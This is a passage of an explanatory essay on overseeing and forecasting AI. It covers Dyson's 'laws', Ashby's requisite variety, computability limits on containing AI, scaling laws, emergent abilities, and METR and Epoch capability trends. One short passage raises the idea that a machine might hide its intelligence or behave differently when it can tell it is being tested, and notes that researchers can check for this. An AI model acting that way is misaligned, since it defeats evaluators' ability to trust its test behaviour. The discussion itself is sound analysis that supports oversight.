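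Engineers at the company that runs the map write the routing rules, and they can still keep cars away from a school or switch the whole service off. But they don't control the traffic that results, and they may find out about a jam in a side street only after the map has caused it. This can happen even if the system isn't intelligent. Dyson thinks people worry too much about machine intelligence and too little about control.

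The continuous side of his distinction is weaker. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson (2019) told scientists that even the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum, the infinitely many values between any two points on a line. The computer designer Danny Hillis objected that every real signal contains noise, which hides fine differences. The physicist Seth Lloyd added that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had settled the matter in the 1940s. By Shannon's formula, a channel of bandwidth B with signal power S and noise power N carries at most B · log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second. A 3,000-hertz line whose signal is a thousand times as strong as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits a second, whether the signal is continuous or not.

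Dyson admitted that he was "definitely making too much" of the distinction. Hillis pointed out that people also confuse it with the separate question of whether a machine stores its algorithm apart from its structure or has it built in. That question is the important one for oversight, because engineers can look up a stored instruction but have to work out what a pattern of connections does.

### Ashby's law and the complexity of a controller

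*The Third Law* sets out three laws of artificial intelligence, which Dyson repeats in *Analogia* (2020). The first is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. If this were true, people could never control a machine more complex than themselves. Dyson attributes the first law to the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, but Ashby's law of requisite variety is a more limited result about counting.

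A regulator responds to each disturbance, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Here is a small case with four disturbances, two responses and outcomes labelled a to d.

| Disturbance | Outcome with response 1 | Outcome with response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

No outcome appears twice in a column, because the same response to different disturbances gives different results. Each response can therefore turn only one disturbance into outcome a, so two responses can do this for at most two disturbances. The regulator can at best limit the results to two outcomes, such as a and c. With 64 disturbances and 8 responses, each outcome can result from at most 8 disturbances, so there must be at least 64/8 = 8 outcomes. The regulator would need 64 responses to limit the results to a single outcome.

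If variety is measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction, so 6 bits of disturbance minus 3 bits of response leaves 3 bits of outcome. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the general formula as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where E is the outcomes, D the disturbances, R the responses and K buffering, or passive protection such as insulation. If insulation reduces the effect of the 64 disturbances to that of 8, K is 3 bits, and 8 responses are enough to hold one outcome steady. Heylighen and Joslyn therefore reject the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as much variety as the disturbances. They point to a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

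Dyson's version makes an even stronger claim, because it compares the complexity of two whole systems. But a regulator needs to match only the variety that affects what it regulates. A living room holds roughly 10²⁷ molecules of air, yet a thermostat that can only turn the heating on and off keeps the room at a comfortable temperature.

A later theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which Crutchfield discusses in *Requisite Complexity*, comes closer to Dyson's wording. It holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But the model can leave out almost everything, because the theorem requires only that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given state in the same way. The same response may be used for millions of states. In this sense, the thermostat models the room as either too cold or warm enough.

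Ashby also thought that people can control a system without knowing it completely. The last part of his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, deals with very large systems. Psych Safety's summary of the book explains that these systems are too big to specify fully, so people have to regulate them with incomplete knowledge.

Ashby's work implies a limit on oversight, because how much a regulator can control depends on how much information reaches it. He estimates that people read about 200 words a minute, at about 10 bits a word. At that rate, a supervisor can read 96,000 words in an eight-hour day. If a machine produces a million words of records a day, one supervisor can read less than a tenth of them and can't respond to anything that appears only in the rest. A summary solves the problem only if it keeps the differences the supervisor needs to respond to.

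The counting argument assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes, so it doesn't apply to an off switch. Stopping a machine has much the same result whatever it was about to do, which means one response can cover every case. But the operator loses the machine's work, and Wiener's concern remains, because the operator still has to know when to press the switch.

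### Von Neumann on describing complicated things

Dyson's second law is that the simplest description of a complex system's behaviour is the system itself, so trying to reduce it to a formula makes matters more complicated. He credits von Neumann, who raised the idea in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealised neurons can do anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann wondered whether everything a brain does can be described that way. Defining a triangle is fairly easy, but it is much harder to define what makes any two pictures look alike. He suggested that the simplest account of visual likeness might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

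Von Neumann offered this as a possibility, but Dyson makes it the defining characteristic of complexity. It doesn't work well as a definition. If we measure the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it, fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by 10 bits or more, because there are too few short programs. Nearly every random string is therefore close to its own simplest description, even though random strings do nothing intelligent.

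Trained networks, however, can usually be compressed. Engineers often round each of a network's numbers from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and may change the network's behaviour only slightly. The smaller file is no easier to understand, so a file's length is a poor guide to whether people can understand the network.

Overseers rarely need a complete description of a machine. A sailor can use a forecast of strong winds without following every molecule of air, and a bank that wants to know whether a program can move money without approval does not need an account of everything else the program does. Von Neumann's idea is a problem for overseers only if their specific question also has no short answer.

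Von Neumann made a related point, more relevant to AI, in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He said that it is easier to predict what simple objects will do than to build them, but that in the complicated parts of formal logic it is harder to tell what an object can do than to produce it.

### The third law and its loophole

According to the third law, any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. The two halves are equivalent, since each rules out a system that is both understandable and intelligent.

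Dyson neither defines the terms of his law nor derives it from anything, so it is not a theorem. It could be true by definition, since people tend to stop calling a skill intelligent once they see how a machine does it, but then no one could use it to predict which machines people will be able to oversee. The law is most useful when read as an observation about brains and large trained networks, and other cases could contradict it.

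IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a possible counterexample to Dyson's law. Its designers knew its method, which was to examine up to 200 million positions a second and score them with a formula they could read. But they could not predict its moves without doing the same search. Deep Blue contradicts the law if understanding a machine means knowing its method, but not if it means predicting its behaviour. A defender of Dyson could also reply that chess is too narrow to count as intelligence.

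AIXI, a hypothetical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is far less narrow. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The definition fits in a few lines, and in theory the agent would learn to do well in a very wide range of environments. It can't be built, because no computer can carry out the full calculation. AIXI shows that general intelligence can be defined simply, but it leaves open whether a machine that could be built would need a more complicated definition.

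Complicated machines can be understandable. A modern processor contains tens of billions of transistors, more than anyone can keep in mind, but engineers build it in layers, so they can use a circuit for adding numbers without knowing about its transistors. This works because the parts have separate jobs. Training rewards a network for good results but doesn't require it to have parts that people can study one at a time. This is a better reason than complexity alone to expect the third law to hold for trained networks.

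People can build something without understanding it. Dyson calls this the "loophole" in the third law, which might otherwise be reassuring because it implies that people who do not understand intelligence cannot create it. In a passage from *Analogia* quoted in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021), he notes that some inventions start with theory and others start with building something that works. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, for instance, was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Turing saw in 1950 that the loophole would apply to learning machines, because their teachers would often know very little about what was going on inside them. Samuel's assurance that understanding has to come before capability is wrong because of the same loophole.

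### How well trained networks fit the argument

Developers used this loophole to build the AI systems of the 2020s, training them instead of writing rules for them to follow. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that systems such as ChatGPT are much more like people than computer programs.

Dyson has so far been wrong about the hardware. He distinguished real neural networks from digital simulations of them, and expected drones, self-driving cars and phones to create demand for chips that build the network directly into silicon. In an episode of the podcast AI and You recorded after *Analogia*, he still thought computer companies were missing out on analog computing. But the leading models of 2026 are the kind of simulations he expected to be replaced, and they run on digital processors.

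This matters for oversight because digital networks are much easier to examine than brains. Developers can read every weight, the number that sets the strength of a connection. They can copy the network, rerun it on the same input, change some weights and compare the results, or restore an earlier version. Dyson told the 2019 meeting that an analog control system has no program in which changing a bit would change the outcome. People can make such changes in a trained network, although they may not know in advance which bits to change.

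Reading a network's weights does not by itself explain what the network does, but researchers have made some progress in working out what groups of weights do. This work would be far harder if the networks were analog in Dyson's sense.

### Whether anyone could prove an AI good

Dyson concludes that "provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI will always rest on faith. He gives no formal argument, but one from computability theory, the study of what programs can work out, seems to support him.

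Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a second program that takes any program's code and uses the decider to check whether that program stops when given its own code. The second program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own code, the second program does the opposite of what the decider predicted, so the decider is wrong either way.

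In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever send an order to launch missiles. Given any program P and an input, we could write a new program that first runs P on that input in isolation and then sends the order. The new program sends the order exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

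In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same construction to AI. They imagined a containment procedure that is given a complete description of the world, works out whether an AI program would harm people, and stops the program if it would. They assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including one that runs an arbitrary program P and then does harm. No containment procedure can be right about every such program. In a discussion of ChatGPT, the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker similarly says that Turing's proof leaves no way to predict the behaviour of arbitrary computations.

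These theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. It is easy to prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops will never launch a missile. Programmers, and more recently AI systems, have proved much harder things about real software. Developers can also use a cautious checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. Such a checker can avoid ever approving a dangerous program, though it would reject many harmless ones.

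Turing's problem also disappears if developers limit how long a program can run. A typical language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, and its developers can cap the number of words, so it always stops. Developers could then find out what it does with a given input by running it in a safe place, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

There are also practical reasons to doubt that anyone will prove a powerful AI good. A proof needs an exact statement of the claim, and nobody has an exact definition of "good". It also needs a model of the machine's surroundings. Engineers might prove that a robot arm never moves faster than a metre a second, but whether it can injure someone depends on who is standing nearby and what the arm is holding. For a machine that acts across the whole economy, they would need to model all of that activity.

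Dyson may therefore be right that nobody will have a complete proof, but his choice between faith and proof leaves out ordinary evidence. Nobody proves that a new aircraft will never crash, but passengers have good reasons to board because engineers test it, add safety margins and investigate failures. People could trust an AI system on similar grounds if its behaviour in tests reliably predicted its behaviour afterwards.

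Dyson has a reason to doubt this too. At the 2019 meeting he proposed that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence. This idea is untestable as stated, because a machine that has no intelligence would pass as easily as one that hides it. But a machine might well behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it, and researchers can check for that.

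### *Analogia* and after

When the art historian Caroline Jones asked Dyson at the same meeting whether he was recommending faith in the goodness of AI, he said no, and called himself more suspicious than Wiener. *Analogia*, which is calmer in tone, divides the history of people, nature and machines into four epochs: hand tools, machines that make machines, digital codes that copy themselves, and a present in which people are still in the loop but no longer in control. Dyson compares this last epoch to the first, when people lived among forces they neither controlled nor fully understood, though the comparison leaves out how often those forces killed people. Shepherd Express reads the book as saying that a return to such a world might be a good thing.

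*George Dyson*, a more recent portrait from the National Academies, describes him as less concerned about catastrophe than about "Good AI" that works so well that people gradually hand over their judgement, critical thinking and even curiosity. This worry is close to Butler's fear of dependence and does not rely on any of the three laws. Even if engineers could explain everything a machine did, people who had stopped checking its work might no longer be able to tell when it was wrong.

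## Scaling laws and unpredicted skills, 2020 to 2024

People may be able to forecast how well a trained network will work even if they can't explain how it works. Kurzweil had forecast how much computing a given sum would buy, which left open what a machine with that much computing could do. In 2020 a team mostly at OpenAI offered scaling laws for language models, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's pretraining loss from its size, data and training compute.

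### Power laws for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, from 768 to 1.5 billion, and the amount of training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They also varied the networks' shape, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide. Then they measured each model's loss on text it had not seen.

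A model's shape changed the loss by only a few percent. Size, data and compute mattered much more, and the loss fell as a power of each one, provided the other two were not in short supply. For model size, the fit was L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5%. For compute, the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

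Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the scaling laws hold, but they estimated where the laws should fail. At large enough scales, the compute trend predicts a lower loss than the data trend allows, so at least one of them must break. The team estimated that the trends cross at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

Unlike Kurzweil's curve, a scaling law contains no dates. To say when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster also has to predict how much compute developers will buy and how efficiently they will use it.

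### Chinchilla and the formula

According to the 2020 scaling laws, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

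Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways: by taking the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, by varying model size at nine fixed levels of compute, and by fitting a formula to all the results. By all three methods, model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, both should grow about 3.2 times.

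Much of the disagreement came from the training schedules. Training adjusts a model in smaller steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and recorded losses partway through, before the steps had shrunk. This made models trained on less text look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Model size also contributed, because most of the 2020 models were much smaller than those of 2022 and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

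The fitted formula is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens, E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. A/N^0.34 is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^0.28 is the extra loss from limited data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

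The team tested its result by building a model with those dimensions, Chinchilla. It used about as much training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla's score was already above the 63.4% that human forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and lost in four. This was a real test of the advice, although it compared only two large models.

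In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in the Chinchilla formula. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the colours of its dots, then refitted the formula to get L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658, where L is loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio the Chinchilla team had actually used.

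The table gives the loss under both sets of constants. The third row is a hypothetical model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
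| Unlimited | – | – | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions give almost the same predictions for the models of 2022 but diverge further out. They also differ on how much room for improvement Chinchilla had left, 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in tests on real models. When fitted to small runs, the Chinchilla formula predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that reasonable differences in curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

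### Forecasting GPT-4

Careful developers could still predict a large model's loss from much smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without any results from the run. The team trained small models by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and c is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows. They used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. On the published chart, GPT-4's actual loss falls on the fitted curve.

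The team also tried to predict a skill, GPT-4's ability to solve the programming problems in HumanEval. A model passes a problem if its code works. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's results from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The prediction was very accurate for the one group shown in the report and almost as accurate for the other five, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

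This is the best early evidence that developers can forecast a large model's performance before they finish training it. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation. The forecast also covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. The report gives no such forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%. The report says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

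### Skills that seemed to appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth improvement in loss could hide changes in what models can do, just as an economy's smooth growth doesn't show which technologies drive it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities it called emergent, meaning that small models lack them and large models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

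Smaller versions of GPT-3, spanning several orders of magnitude in training compute, got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right. Accuracy rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter version, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA did not make the same jump until about 10²³ operations, so the threshold for one family of models was a poor guide to another. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

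Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows that a skill can appear with scale even after larger models have failed to improve. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Chinchilla failed too. Google's PaLM then scored above chance with about five times Chinchilla's compute and no major change of design.

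Some techniques also worked only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only if the model had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more. A developer who tried this on a small model would have had good reason to drop the idea.

### How much the scoring rule explains

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and the scorer accepts an answer of k tokens only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the model's expected score is p^k. When answers are long, such as 20 tokens, a steady rise in p then produces a sudden rise in the score.

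| Accuracy per token | Exact answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the exact-match score on 20-token answers from 12% to 82%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly. Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 gets about one answer in 1,250 right, so on a test of 200 questions it will probably score zero and seem to have no ability.

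Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept exact scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and credit only when the right option is the model's top choice. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict scoring rule.

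Their reply shows that a jump on a chart does not prove a jump inside the model. It also gives forecasters something better to track, since p can be estimated from small models long before they can pass the test. But users still need the whole answer to be right. A payment instruction with one wrong digit is useless or harmful, so for the bank that receives it, the move from 12% to 82% is a real and sudden change in what the model is good for.

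Forecasting per-token accuracy, p, and converting it to an exact-match score doesn't fully solve the problem, because the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast for p is 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, the predicted score on a 20-token answer is 67% and the actual score is 82%. On a 200-token answer, the scores are 2% and 13%. Results from small models also can't give early warning of a dangerous skill that nobody has thought to test.

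*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A model may raise the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.40 and still go from right to wrong if the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.45. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how the probability spreads over all the options.

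Continuous scoring does not remove every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. The results still started to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported cases but not all, since other studies have found sharp changes in continuous measures and inside single training runs. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who claimed only that some of the reported abilities were mirages.

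### Predicting benchmark scores, 2025 and 2026

If pretraining loss is predictable, forecasters can try to predict benchmark scores from it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or followed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices.

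*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with models of every size and training method falling on one curve from loss to benchmark results. Differences in method partly explain the apparent conflict with the earlier finding. The second study averaged over several benchmarks, which smooths out the oddities of each, and on the hard ones it measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of whether it gave that answer. The choice of training data also matters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that loss tracks capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

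Forecasting benchmark scores may not require predicting loss first. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores directly from compute. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers after adjusting for lucky guesses, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.3, a model with an adjusted score of 50% would score 71% with ten times the compute and 84% with a hundred times.

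Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted this to smaller models and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. They found that predicting loss first, and then benchmark scores from loss, was less accurate because the errors of the two steps add up.

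A forecast that is off by two points is accurate enough to help plan a training run. But this one extrapolated only 6.7 times, compared with a thousandfold for GPT-4. The team also fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so it predicts how a skill will improve once it has appeared. It can't predict the appearance of skills that small models don't yet show, which were the ones that worried Wei and colleagues.

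Another approach is to look for early signs specific to each task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. Task-specific measures predicted the scores better than loss or compute did. This forecast extends further, to about 18 times as many steps, but only within the training of a single model.

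### Better data and reinforcement learning

All these laws assume that developers keep training models in the same way, but training methods change. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44. Someone who knew the exact 2019 curve and how much compute developers would use in 2025 would still have been far too pessimistic about benchmark scores. The experiments were small, however, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models.

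Reinforcement learning was a bigger change. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI found that it did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning, so pretraining accounted for most of its score. But from 2024 onwards, developers put much more compute into rewarding models for correct solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for this training, which can now make two models with the same parameters, data and pretraining loss differ greatly in capability.

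The computation needed to generate text also changed which model is worth training. By the usual estimate, a model with N parameters needs about 6N operations for each token it is trained on and 2N for each token it writes. Once it has written three times as many tokens as it was trained on, writing has used as much computation as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at each problem, and after release it writes for millions of users, so a small model saves a great deal of computation.

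By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla reaches the same loss when trained on 2.6 times as much text, or about 100 tokens per parameter. Pretraining takes 30% more compute, but generating each token afterwards takes half as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats 20 tokens per parameter as best only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Patel and Han estimate that the leading models use up to 100 times that ratio.

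Pretraining loss is still worth tracking. But the two-point errors found at Apple come from models that had only been pretrained, and there is little reason to expect the same accuracy after a long stage of reinforcement learning. Researchers have to test finished models to find out how fast they are improving.

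## Tracking capability over time, 2025 and 2026

An ordinary benchmark can compare models only while they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models that would both score 0% on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older, much easier benchmark. To follow progress over several years, researchers need a scale that covers both weak and strong models. The research nonprofit METR built one based on how long tasks take people, and the research group Epoch AI built another by combining many benchmarks.

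### The time horizon

METR's measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The team assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software and machine-learning work. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people 1 to 30 seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest takes about 30 hours.

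To find these lengths, METR timed software engineers and other specialists with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

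For each model, the team fitted a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. With a typical β of 0.86, o3 would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

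METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

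### From seven months to four

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. When Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic chart, the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). But o3 lay clearly above the line, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time in 2024 was possibly four months.

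In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The new doubling times were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

These differences matter a lot for planning. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 167-hour work month requires 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167).

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from one hour to a work month |
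|---|---|---|
| Models of 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 52 months |
| Models of 2024, original tasks | 4 months | 30 months |
| Models since 2023, enlarged set | 131 days | 32 months |
| Models since 2024, enlarged set | 89 days | 22 months |

The estimates for recent years are based on few models, and part of the change in doubling time came from the new tasks. On the original task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The enlarged set gave a shorter doubling time because it lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the spread of difficulty is probably slightly different in the added tasks.

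### Joining 38 benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the method can compare a model tested only on the easy one with a model tested only on the hard one.

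The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty therefore scores 50%. A computer adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The team fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, because the scores alone don't determine a zero point or a unit. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts a small gap between them on WinoGrande, with scores of 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and slope 3, it predicts 4% and 50%.

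The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, even though the calculation uses no dates. It also uses no task lengths, but its results agree fairly well with METR's. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from capability (C) to time horizon, horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, which gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. Equal gains in C therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors. They report a doubling time of about five months, but the conversion and the yearly gain of 0.55 units imply about four.

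Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe every strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. An index like this tracks models' general capability better than it predicts a particular skill.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the earlier data only, used it to predict the following months, then added one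 more AI model to the data and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly.

They found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

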